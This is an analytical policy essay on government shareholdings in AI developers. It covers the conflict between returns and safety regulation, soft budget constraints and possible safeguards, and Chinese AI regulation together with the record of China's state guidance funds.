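The effect also depends on which companies the government owns shares in. If a delay sends OpenAI's customers to another American lab, the Treasury collects tax on that lab's higher profits instead. A fund with 5 per cent of every lab would also recover some of its loss on OpenAI through its shares in the other lab. A government with shares only in OpenAI would not, and would have a reason to regulate OpenAI more leniently than its rivals. Altman's proposal that every lab contribute the same share would remove most of that favouritism,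 but the fund would still lose money from a rule that delayed every lab.

The newsletter Scenarica gives the example of a six-month hold that cuts a lab's value by 10 per cent. It estimates that the government would lose more than $2 billion on a 5 per cent stake, but the correct figure is nearly $4.3 billion. Even that loss is small for a government that runs a deficit of around 6 per cent of national income.

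### Companies that expect a rescue

A government stake might also make the company itself less careful. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described the problem around 1980, when he was studying state firms in socialist economies. A private firm that keeps losing money eventually closes, so its budget is a hard constraint. A Hungarian state firm could lose money for years because the authorities would cover the loss with a subsidy, a tax concession, an easy loan or a higher official price. Kornai called this a **soft budget constraint**. Managers who were confident of a rescue took less trouble to avoid losses.

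The same reasoning applies to safety when an accident could ruin the developer. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and reduces the chance of such an accident by *d*. The accident would cost the shareholders *L*, and they expect the state to cover a fraction *r* of that loss. A company that cares only about its shareholders will pay for the precaution if

c < (1 − r) × d × L

Suppose extra security costs $100 million and cuts the chance of losing the $852 billion company by one in a thousand. If shareholders expect no rescue, they will pay for the precaution because it is worth $852 million to them. If they expect the state to cover 90 per cent of the loss, it is worth only about $85 million to them, which is less than it costs.

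A rescue doesn't always protect shareholders, though. When the government rescued the insurer AIG in the 2008 financial crisis, it took about 92 per cent of the company, leaving little for the previous owners. If shareholders expect that treatment, *r* is close to zero and they have almost as much to fear as before. Managers may still expect to keep their jobs.

A hard budget constraint can also be bad for safety. A developer running out of cash has a strong reason to release a model before the tests are finished, and the promise of government support would let it wait. Ideally the state would rescue developers from ordinary commercial failure but let them go bankrupt after a safety failure. It would struggle to convince anyone that it would allow the bankruptcy, since after an accident it would still want to save the jobs, the data centres and the services that other companies depend on.

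It is debatable whether a 5 per cent stake would make a rescue more likely. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that OpenAI is in financial trouble and wants to show investors that the government is on its side. He says that with the government as its "chief salesperson", the company would win enough contracts to stay in business. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, disagrees that OpenAI is short of capital. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) also suspects that the labs may be looking for insurance, partly against their struggle to make a profit.

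Governments also rescue companies in which they hold no stake, as Washington did in 2008, when it feared that their collapse would damage the economy. Mallaby thinks the United States could manage without OpenAI because it has several other leading labs. If he is right, the government has little reason to rescue OpenAI now, so a stake would raise the chance of a rescue more than it would for a company already too important to fail.

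### Where the conflict would bite

The danger is greatest for an agency judged on returns. In scenarica's account, a fund manager sits in on the meeting about a dangerous model and points out what a delay would cost. She is doing her job, which is to earn money for the public, and isn't corrupt. The newsletter predicts that professionalism will prevail in any single case, but that the pressure will affect decisions over a hundred cases. The choice of agency could make this prediction more or less likely to come true.

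The Commerce Department would be a poor choice to hold the AI shares. If Congress chose it, one secretary would be responsible for both the fund's returns and the export controls that reduce them. In 2026 Commerce imposed such controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models because it thought they lacked adequate safeguards against misuse, and lifted them within weeks. Commerce also took part in 17 of the about 30 deals since January 2025 in which federal agencies took stakes in companies, by CFR's count.

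**Politicians who take credit for the share price** would have a similar problem, and regular payments to voters would add to it, though voters might not notice the cost of one delay. The $8.5 billion loss under the Sanders plan comes to about $24 a person, which at a 5 per cent annual payout would cut each person's cheque by roughly $1.20 a year. A president who had boasted about the fund's value would notice the loss sooner than voters would, particularly before an election.

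The third place is **the protection of a national champion**, a company the government treats as the country's main hope in an industry. Scenarica expects officials to defend a state-backed lab as America's answer to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Officials who believed this would worry less about a $0.85 billion loss than about falling behind China, and would resist delays even if the shares were worthless. A government can adopt a champion without buying shares, but owning part of just one lab would make the choice more obvious and harder to reverse.

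### Safeguards and what they give up

The simplest safeguard is for the government to hold non-voting shares. A president couldn't use them to dismiss a chief executive or make a lab serve his party, which would answer part of Sacks's worry. But the government would lose just as much money from a delayed release, so it would still have a conflict of interest as a regulator. It would also give up the power to stop a release from inside the company.

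**Putting the shares in citizens' own accounts** would mean the government did not own them. Semafor reports that Altman had in mind a mix of Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Mallaby estimates that 5 per cent of the 12 largest American AI companies would be worth a little under $20,000 per citizen under 18. No fund manager would then have a reason to oppose a delay, but millions of parents might. The government would have no shareholder votes, and families with small holdings would be unlikely to coordinate theirs.

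**An independent holder** could keep the votes but separate them from day-to-day politics. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the government's stakes for CFR, suggests a fund run by people who are "somewhat insulated from politics", but adds that this may be too much to ask. After the Supreme Court's ruling in June, a president could probably dismiss the fund's managers if it sat inside the executive branch. If the insulation held, it would block good instructions as well as bad ones. An alarmed president couldn't order the fund to vote against a release, and its managers would vote that way only if their legal mandate ranked safety above returns.

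A government could also **separate the regulator from the fund**. The two would report to different officials, and the fund would have no say in release decisions or the regulator's budget. This most directly addresses the problem of a regulatory agency being judged on investment returns. But complete separation would prevent the regulator from using what government directors learn inside the company. It would be better to require directors to report safety problems to the regulator, while never giving the regulator estimates of what its decisions cost the fund. The reporting requirement would need an exception to the directors' duty of confidentiality, and companies might respond by telling directors less.

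Even if one agency holds the shares and another regulates the lab, the president is in charge of both and may want the share price to rise. Congress could reduce that problem by writing the safety requirement into law, so that a lab had to pass a specified test whatever the president wanted. But a test fixed in law is less flexible and can miss a new kind of danger.

Anthropic reportedly prefers **a tax instead of shares**, which would give the government no votes or board seats. Scenarica thinks this would keep the regulator honest because "a taxing state can still afford to say no". The example above suggests a smaller difference, since an extra tax of about four percentage points on profits would give the government the same financial interest in a lab as a 5 per cent stake. The tax's advantage is that there would be no share price for a fund manager to defend or a president to boast about.

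## The case that a state's aims matter more than its shares

Some argue that shares matter little where the state already has strong legal powers, whereas supporters and critics of public ownership both expect shares to change how a government behaves. A state with such powers can direct companies it doesn't own, so a stake adds to safety only if the state already wants safety. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) supplied much of the evidence for this view in *Beyond Ownership*, concluding that the Chinese state has less control over the firms it owns, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

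### An order to leave property and an order to freeze prices

In March 2010 the Chinese government was trying to slow the rise in house prices. SASAC, the agency that holds the central government's shares in its largest companies, ordered 78 state firms to get out of property, which was not their main business. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had complied, and many of the 78 had expanded their property businesses instead.

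Also in 2010, the state planning agency was worried about food prices. It called in executives of the main cooking oil producers and told them to freeze prices for four months. The agency had no formal power over cooking oil prices, but the producers complied.

Milhaupt and Zheng attribute the state's weak control over its own firms partly to the layers of oversight involved. Officials have to monitor managers and be monitored themselves, and some of the business groups have more than 100 subsidiaries. The state can also own shares without having any say in management. State bodies held 51 per cent of the holding company behind ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, but had agreed by contract to let the private minority shareholders run the business in return for a guaranteed minimum profit.

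Private firms obey officials because they depend on them for cheap loans, stock-market listings and permission to enter a market. At 95 of the 100 largest private companies, the founder or controller had belonged to a state or party body such as a people's congress.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. A four-month price freeze costs far less than giving up a lucrative property business, so which companies obeyed may have depended more on how much they stood to lose than on the channel the order came through. Milhaupt and Zheng also cite two state-owned distillers, Maotai and Wuliangye, which dropped their minimum resale prices after the planning agency warned that these broke competition law. Milhaupt and Zheng stress that the state acted as a regulator, not as a shareholder. But a province and a city owned the distillers, so the central agency had no shares to vote. The article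 also predates Xi Jinping's campaign to write the Communist Party's role into state companies' charters, which may have made their managers more obedient.

Milhaupt and Zheng call their evidence circumstantial and don't argue that ownership is irrelevant. But their cases show that a state can fail to change the behavior of a company it owns outright, and that an official can sometimes do so without holding any shares. The property order is the closer comparison for AI, because postponing a frontier model for six months in the middle of a race is a big sacrifice, and a state that can get prices frozen may still be unable to get a company to make it.

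Governments elsewhere also direct companies without owning them. In March 2009 the Obama administration forced out General Motors' chief executive by threatening to withhold bailout money, and it did not acquire its 60 per cent stake until June. Washington held no shares in Anthropic, but its 2026 export controls on the company forced two models offline, as goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) recounts.

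### What Chinese law requires of every developer

The Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, were China's first specific regulation of generative AI services, according to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost any popular chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, they need the regulator's clearance before launch. These requirements apply equally to state-owned and private companies.

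A 2024 technical standard shows which risks the regulator wants tested. The developer assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must give acceptable answers to 90 per cent. The risks include subversion, separatism, discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The list does not include help with making a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. Elsewhere the standard tells developers to be cautious about models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but sets no test for these abilities.

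Other binding duties also concern what users see and how it affects them. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file data. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. According to a University of Cologne analysis, providers of these chatbots also need a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The final version of the rules bans virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

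China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI. The law firm HSF Kramer lists state support for research, algorithms and infrastructure as the article's first provisions. The article also provides for better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, interprets it as a policy signal that gives developers no new binding obligations. Lawmakers added the article after work on a comprehensive AI law had stalled, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025). The amendments also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter*. A frontier developer could easily pay that, and would have much more to fear from losing permission to operate.

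Courts may address dangerous capabilities before the regulator does. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court wants judges to hold providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A developer that skipped an obvious test could therefore lose a lawsuit, but only after someone had been harmed.

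Chinese regulators remain focused on content and information security, and the country's frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. This is the best evidence that a state's aims matter more than its shares. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can already hold up the launch of any public chatbot, and it uses that power mainly to control what chatbots say. It could add a pathogen test to its pre-launch assessment without the state buying any shares.

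However, it would need more than the wish to do so. Officials who can recognise a forbidden political answer may be unable to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. The filing duty also applies only to services offered to the public, so it doesn't cover a model that a developer trains and uses only in-house. A government director on the developer's board might learn about such a model even if the regulator didn't.

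### What Chinese officials say they want

Chinese officials' interest in AI's dangers has grown quickly. In 2025 the Politburo held its first meeting devoted to AI since 2018, AI Safety in China reported. That September TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a second version of its AI safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework isn't binding but could preview standards and perhaps regulations. Its more than 30 measures include a way to return a model to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But AI Safety in China also reported that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control over advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near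 term.

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi spoke of AI "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase about AI in particular. An analyst in DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that this doesn't clearly show concern about AI systems pursuing their own goals. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can also mean that it obeys the Party or doesn't depend on foreign technology.

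The standards committee, TC260, was more specific two months later. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control. The framework also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

In early November 2026 the planning agency promised faster AI legislation, along with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports. The standards could close the gap in the filing system if they became binding and covered dangerous capabilities, because they would apply before a model reached the public.

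Later that month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very rapidly and could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

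In May, one expert on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that China's leaders were considering AI safety but hadn't made up their minds about it. Statements since then suggest that they take the danger more seriously, but don't yet show that they would accept a costly delay to avoid it.

### Whether investing changes the aims

A state's aims may change after it invests, though the third view treats them as fixed beforehand. Officials who have staked public money and their own careers on an industry may resist slowing it down, even if they cared about safety at the start.

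Milhaupt and Zheng themselves describe how this could happen. They use "capture" to mean that firms win favours by aligning with political leaders' goals. A firm can bribe officials, but in China it can also offer them economic growth. A 1994 tax reform cut local governments' share of revenue and gave them more to pay for, so they competed for businesses that would bring in tax. Provincial leaders were also more likely to be promoted when their economies did well. A mayor whose city has invested in an AI developer might lose both revenue and a promotion if a safety agency held back the developer's model.

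The planning agency has a similar conflict of interest, since it helped launch the national venture capital fund and has now promised the safety standards. If those standards turn out to be weak, the officials' stake in the industry's success will be one possible reason.

A state can want its AI developers to succeed without owning shares in them. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, before DeepSeek or Moonshot existed. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a worldwide slowdown in September 2026, the analyst Lian Jye Su said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, and called AI a "core sovereignty capability". Companies can also capture a state that holds no shares in them. Huawei belonged to its employees, and it gained state support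 after building a better telephone switch than its rivals. To show that investment changes a state's aims, critics would need to find that officials who have put state money into a developer are more lenient than officials who merely want the industry to grow.

Even a small change in aims could cancel what the shares add. Suppose a government is willing to order a delay for 20 per cent of dangerous releases, and its orders succeed 90 per cent of the time. It then delays 18 per cent of dangerous releases. The table compares the effect of buying shares that make every order succeed with the effect of becoming twice as willing to order a delay.

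| Government with strong legal powers | Willing to order a delay | Orders that succeed | Dangerous releases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Shares, same aims | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Shares, slightly weaker aims | 18% | 100% | 18% |
| No shares, stronger aims | 40% | 90% | 36% |

Here the shares add only two percentage points, and that gain disappears if owning them makes officials a tenth less willing to act. A government with weak legal powers has more to gain. If shares raised its success rate from 30 to 60 per cent, it would benefit unless its willingness to act fell by more than half. The third view is therefore most convincing for a state like China, and less so for a government that would struggle to stop a release by law.

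### Where the three views part

Six factual questions would help decide between these views.

1. **How well have China's guidance funds performed?** If they mostly wasted their money or followed private investors, they did little to decide which developers grew. If they kept frontier developers alive, officials have more to protect.

2. **What do state investors hold in Chinese AI developers?** The case for ownership needs votes, vetoes or board seats, and money doesn't always buy them. DeepSeek's founder kept full voting control in a 50 billion yuan funding round that included government money, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

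3. **What conditions come with equity, loans and computing power?** A government can ask for almost anything before it pays. If it demands local jobs and its money back but never a safety test, its aims are the likelier obstacle.

4. **Do governments enforce safety rules on firms they own?** Critics of state ownership expect inspectors to go easier on these firms than on private ones. Older industries such as mining and nuclear power have long enough records to test this.

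5. **How do safety requirements reach privately financed labs?** Ownership adds little if laws, customers and insurers can already make a lab test a model or hold it back. It could add a lot if labs can ignore them all when a release is valuable enough.

6. **Are state-backed developers more careful than private ones?** The fairest comparison is within one country, where both kinds face the same laws. If they behave alike there, the third view gains support. A difference would need more explanation, because the state may have chosen to invest in firms that were already more careful, or less.

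## How well China's guidance funds have performed

A government that wants to favour careful AI developers through investment needs funds that can find promising firms, persuade them to take the money and help them survive. China's guidance funds have a mixed record. Many raised less than they planned or left the money in the bank, and fund managers with government shareholders report lower returns than private ones. Yet AI firms that took government money later increased their software output faster than firms with private backers. A fund can lose money while building an industry, or earn a good return from companies that would have done as well without it. Financial return, firm growth, technical progress and duplication therefore need separate evidence.

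### Money that never reached a company

Luong and colleagues based their 2021 assessment on hundreds of Chinese documents, generally from 2014 to 2020, including audits, interviews and market research. In 2018, the National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture capital guidance funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Local sponsors often limited a fund to an industry or area with few suitable companies. Many regions set up AI funds even though they had few AI firms, and some managers backed companies that barely qualified.

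Many guidance funds appear to have made no investments. At the end of 2021, Zero2IPO's database listed 1,849 funds, of which 480 had reached their fundraising target and only 633 had a recorded investment. The true share of inactive funds was probably lower than two-thirds, because some of the others were still raising money and the database can miss undisclosed deals. Officials gain no influence over a developer through money that a fund has not invested.

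Weak management was another problem. A 2016 national audit of 235 funds found that government departments had directly appointed the management companies of 122. In Dalian, 11 of one sub-fund's 15 projects fell short of expectations, and eight were in court by the time the fund tried to get its money out. Shandong's auditors found nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance fund money in loans and asset management products. State-owned investors had little reason to object. A former senior official said they could say they had been following government policy if they lost money in a guidance fund, but would have to answer for a loss in an ordinary commercial fund.

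Local leaders also move on before their funds have produced anything. In 2016 the city of Guiyang, in the poor south-western province of Guizhou, helped set up a fund for big data companies that was supposed to attract at least 100 billion yuan. The provincial leader who had championed the industry left for another post in 2017. Four years later Zero2IPO still had no record of an investment by the fund.

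Auditors look for problems, so their reports show that these failures happened but not how common they were. Luong and colleagues also describe successes. Weifang, a city in Shandong, set up a fund around a local company that had developed an eight-speed automatic gearbox but couldn't afford to mass-produce it. The fund invested 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million in debt, which paid for a production line. The funds most likely to do well had sponsors who accepted some risk and let professional managers choose the investments. Luong and colleagues conclude that even the flawed system was very likely better than handing cash to favoured companies.

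### Returns, and who wants the money

The best evidence on financial returns comes from the firms that manage the funds. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) matched Chinese venture capital and private equity records from 2015 to 2019 with business registrations that show who owns each firm. Managers with any government ownership reported annual returns 10 to 17 percentage points lower than private managers did, depending on whether the comparison adjusted for size and location.

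Fewer than 1,000 of the 6,308 active managers had usable figures, and these managers reported their own returns. Many of the managers with government shareholders probably also managed money from sources other than guidance funds. A lower return isn't necessarily a failure, because a government may accept it in exchange for jobs in a poor region or a technology that private investors won't pay for. Still, the figures suggest that state ownership didn't help these managers pick profitable companies.

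Colonnelli and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether managers wanted government investors. Existing partnerships can't show this, because government investors are also larger than private ones and favour different regions and industries. Working with Zero2IPO in late 2019, the researchers asked 688 managers, who together handled nearly $1 trillion, to each rate 20 invented investors on a scale of 1 to 10. The profiles randomly varied the investor's size, location, government ties and other features. Managers knew the profiles were invented but had a reason to rate them honestly, because Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce them to real investors. The researchers told managers to assume that each investor already wanted to work with them.

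The average rating was about 6.4. The table shows how much government ties changed it.

| Investor's ties, and who was rating | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Any government tie, all managers | −0.11 |
| Central government, all managers | −0.33 |
| Provincial government, all managers | −0.11 |
| Local government, all managers | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| Any government tie, private managers | −0.17 |
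| Any government tie, managers with government owners | +0.02 (could be chance) |

The average effect is small on a ten-point scale, but Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid the government tie. The best-performing private managers disliked government investors most. In a follow-up survey of 361 managers in 2021, managers most often complained that government investors interfered in investment decisions. The advantage they cited most often was help from local government, which may explain why they didn't mind local investors.

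A government that wants to steer AI through its funds may end up with influence over the weaker managers, because the most capable ones can most easily refuse its money. In actual partnerships, government investors and government-owned managers paired up about 1.6 times as often as they would have by chance. Observers often blame favouritism, but Colonnelli and colleagues point out that the best private managers turning the government down could also produce this pattern. Managers disliked money from the central government most, and a national safety policy would have to come from there. They were more willing to accept money from city governments, which have more to gain from a quick model release.

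The experiment covered fund managers, and AI developers might feel differently about a government shareholder. It also measured dislike of government investors in general, but a developer might accept a fixed condition, such as a pathogen test before each release, more readily than an official who keeps changing her mind about the business.

Managers also had more choice of investors in 2019 than they do now, because the state's share of the market's capital has grown. A manager who would rather avoid state money may have no other investor to ask. Government money can also attract other investors. In an experiment by Colonnelli and colleagues, 312 investors rated hypothetical managers. Already having government backers raised a manager's rating by 0.65 points, more than any other feature tested.

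### Faster growth from a lower base

The most favourable evidence is about AI firms. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) combined two investment databases with China's business registry to follow money from 1,863 government funds. Nearly three-quarters of the money went into other funds first, so they traced it through up to four layers of ownership until they had linked more than 90 per cent to companies that made or sold something.

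The study found that government funds invested a total of $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or about $19 million per firm. SCCEI's summary wrongly describes the money as going to 1.4 million AI firms, which would make the average only about $130,000. The 1.4 million are the firms in the registry whose business descriptions contain words such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", and government funds invested in fewer than 1% of them.

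Private funds clustered in rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces had almost none. Government funds were spread more evenly, and were most concentrated in poorer provinces relative to the number of AI firms there. They also chose firms that had produced less software, on average about a third as much as privately backed firms at the time of investment. By the end of 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their software output by around 500 per cent, growing faster than the privately backed firms.

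The low starting point makes the percentage look more impressive. Suppose a government-backed firm goes from 2 software products to 12 while a privately backed one goes from 6 to 30. The government-backed firm's output has grown by 500 per cent and its rival's by 400 per cent, but the rival has added 24 products and the government-backed firm 10. The privately backed firms in the study also finished with more software in total.

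Growth after an investment also doesn't show that the investment caused it. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for each firm's location and when it entered the data, and in some comparisons for its age and earlier software output. They couldn't adjust for factors missing from the data, such as a founder's talent or a government contract that officials knew was coming. If a fund uses such knowledge to pick firms, they will grow quickly even if its money makes no difference.

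One of their findings suggests that this happened. Firms backed by funds from their own area had produced about as much software beforehand as firms backed by outside funds, but they produced more afterwards. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that local funds were good at spotting promising firms using information the researchers couldn't see. The same ability could explain at least part of the difference between firms that got government money and firms that got none.

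The investment also tends to come with other help. Of the 9,623 government-backed AI firms, 4,115 also had private venture money, and a local government that owns part of a firm may give it faster permits or tax breaks. Even if government backing caused the growth, the government's money might have contributed little.

A better test would compare firms that narrowly won government money with firms that narrowly missed it. Many funds score their applicants, so researchers who obtained the scores from enough cities could follow the firms just above and just below the cut-off. The two groups should be similar in talent and prospects, so a lasting difference between them would be much stronger evidence that the funding worked.

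For safety, it matters whether the funds are good at choosing firms or at making them grow. A fund that only chooses well can still invest early in a future frontier developer, when the founder needs money and will accept conditions. But it can't help careful developers outgrow careless ones, because its investment doesn't change whether a firm succeeds.

Government funds might make that difference by attracting private money. The government invested first in about 71 per cent of the AI firms that had both government and private investors. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors respond more to the government's choice of firm than to the money, perhaps because that choice indicates which firms official policy will favour.

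If so, a government that directly backed only developers with good safety testing could draw private money to them too. But only about a fifth of government funds' investments in AI firms are now direct. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that private investors may also follow the government because they expect the firm's connections to be profitable. In that case, they would care about a safety condition only as long as officials kept rewarding the firms that met it.

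### Technical progress is harder to credit to the funds

The number of software products a firm makes is a poor measure of technical progress at the frontier, because a scheduling app and a frontier language model would each count as one product. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed to determine whether the innovation was worth the money, or whether other policies would have produced more of it.

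Chinese AI has plainly advanced, but figures on the use of Chinese models don't show how much state funding contributed. According to Wang, Chinese models processed more text than American ones for the first time in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A month later, Chinese open-weight models made up about 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. These figures measure popularity, which depends on price as well as quality. They also include developers with and without state funding, and DeepSeek, one of the most successful, rose without outside money.

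The case that the funds helped is stronger for chipmaking. The first phase of the national semiconductor fund put 138.7 billion yuan into companies along the supply chain, including the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and several equipment suppliers. Chip factories need a lot of money long before they sell anything, which suits a patient state investor. The state may have affected frontier developers more by funding their chip suppliers than by choosing which developers to fund. Funding suppliers would let the state influence how much computing power developers can get, but would not give it seats on their boards.

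### The rush to build language models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, new Chinese language models appeared in quick succession, in what became known as the "Hundred Model War". By mid-2023 China had at least 130, about 40 per cent of the world's total. According to Wang, such a rush begins when Beijing signals that a technology is a priority, and provinces and cities rewrite their funds' mandates to show that they agree. Private investors then move their money into the same field, and founders follow the money.

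Each city can be acting sensibly even if the result is wasteful. Suppose backing a developer costs a city 1 billion yuan, the market has room for three survivors, and each survivor is worth 8 billion yuan to its home city in taxes and jobs. If ten cities each back one developer and nobody can tell which will survive, each city has a 30 per cent chance of gaining 8 billion yuan. That chance is worth 2.4 billion on average, well above the 1 billion it costs. Cities have reason to keep joining until there are 24, when each city's chance is worth only 1 billion. Together they will have spent 24 billion yuan to gain 24 billion, whereas the country would have spent 3 billion if it could have chosen the three survivors in advance.

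Nobody can pick the surviving developers in advance, so some of the extra spending goes toward finding out which ones are good. But this calculation leaves out career incentives, which make the rush worse. A local official takes less career risk by backing a national priority and failing, since she can say everyone else did the same, than by staying out and having to explain why her city has no AI company.

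Many of the model companies have since accepted lower valuations, switched to other businesses or closed. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush a significant waste of resources, especially computing power. Local governments and companies also proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the facilities stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and more than 100 projects were later scrapped.

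Wang also reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years. That is under 6 per cent of the 1.4 million firms that Beraja and colleagues found in the registry, though the two counts may define an AI company differently. New companies often fail in any industry, and most of the 80,000 can't have been language model developers, since there were only about 130 models to begin with.

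Local funds weren't the only cause of the rush. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all built models they could have paid for without a city's help. No one has measured how many of the 130 models would have existed without state money.

The competition benefited users by cutting the price of using a model through a developer's programming interface by more than 90 per cent. Public cloud use in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times that of the whole of 2024. Wang argues that Beijing tolerates heavy losses for investors because the surviving companies' products are cheap enough to sell abroad, as happened with electric cars. About 500 electric car ventures started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. If the test is whether the survivors can export, a rush of investment can succeed as industrial policy even when most of the money is lost.

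### What the January 2025 reform changed

Beijing has tried to stop cities from copying one another. In January 2025 it published the State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025), which set new rules for funds at every level of government. The rules address several of the problems that Luong and colleagues described:

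- **Competition for companies.** Governments may not set up funds to attract investment to their area. The document also encourages them to reduce or drop requirements that a fund invest a fixed proportion of its money locally.
- **Duplicate funds.** One government should not normally have two funds for the same industry. Provinces must prevent duplicated investment among the cities and counties below them, and the document encourages them to merge overlapping funds.
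- **County funds.** A county that wants a new fund needs a higher government's approval.
- **Fear of losses.** Evaluators should accept normal investment risk and should not judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year. The document encourages governments to excuse managers from blame for a loss if they did their checks properly and followed the rules.
- **Interference.** Government departments may not use administrative orders to interfere in a fund's individual investment decisions.

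These rules are weaker than they look against a rush like the one for language models. If ten cities each have one AI fund, none has broken the rule against duplicates. Stopping the tenth would be up to provincial governments and the national planning agency, which have to guide local governments away from overcapacity. Cities also still have a reason to attract developers despite the ban on funds for attracting investment, because they collect tax from those that succeed there. Many of the provisions only encourage a change, and the document tells governments to keep paying into existing funds and not to disrupt their operations.

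The planning agency and other departments added detail a year later, in January 2026. Experts called the new rules the first comprehensive national framework for where government funds should invest, according to Ouyang and Zhang's *Govt funds for investment in reform focus* (2026). The rules ban several practices, such as loans disguised as share purchases that hide local debt. A separate trial regulation set performance benchmarks for supporting innovation, commercialising research and developing a unified national market. None of the benchmarks listed in the article covers safety. In June the State Council's general office announced closer supervision of government funds as part of wider guidelines on private investment funds, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds* (2026).

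There is little evidence yet that the reform has worked. Wang wrote in 2026 that officials still commonly wanted companies to bring money back to the local economy, and that a broader campaign against excessive competition had produced no meaningful results. Investors had meanwhile turned to humanoid robots. In the first nine months of 2025, after the reform was published, Chinese companies building AI for robots and other machines raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the humanoid market within two years. Some of the money was private, so this doesn't prove that local governments ignored the rules, but it suggests that the reform didn't quickly end the habit of crowding into one field.

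The fund-of-funds sector shrank in the first half of 2026. The reform could have contributed, but so could strained local budgets and the slowdown in private fundraising. A convincing test of the reform would be whether cities now back different industries from their neighbours and whether fewer of their funds sit idle.

Beijing also wants its funds to invest earlier, so the national venture capital guidance fund has a 70 per cent target for seed-stage and early-stage companies. In 2018, such companies made up only about a quarter of guidance funds' investments, according to figures that Luong and colleagues quote. The new target may be easier to meet than it sounds, because earlier rules counted some fairly mature companies as start-ups. If funds meet it, they will create more young companies while the reform is meant to reduce duplication.

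### How many developers a regulator would have to watch

Suppose a safety agency has 40 people who can test a frontier model properly. It would have about one tester for every three developers if there were 130, but five for each if only eight survived. Most of the 130 were probably too far behind the leaders in 2023 to need close attention, and the agency could concentrate on the developers that used the most computing power. But a developer a year behind may gain today's most dangerous capabilities next year, so the agency couldn't ignore the others for long.

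Competition between local funders also weakens any safety condition that one of them sets. If Hangzhou refuses to fund a developer that won't test its models, the developer can move to Hefei, and Hangzhou loses the jobs without making anyone safer. A national condition would prevent this, but the central government would need to know what hundreds of local funds were doing. When crowding drives prices down by 90 per cent and leaves dozens of firms running out of cash, safety tests that bring in no customers are an obvious thing to cut.

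Consolidation would reduce both problems. Fewer funders could agree on a condition more easily, and the surviving developers would have more to lose by breaking it. But the government might find it harder to punish them, because each would matter more to the economy and to the government's AI plans.

How the number of developers falls also matters. If a regulator closes a developer or arranges a merger, it can make someone responsible for the models already in use. If a developer runs out of money, any open weights it released stay in circulation, and there may be nobody left to warn users about a flaw or release a fixed version.

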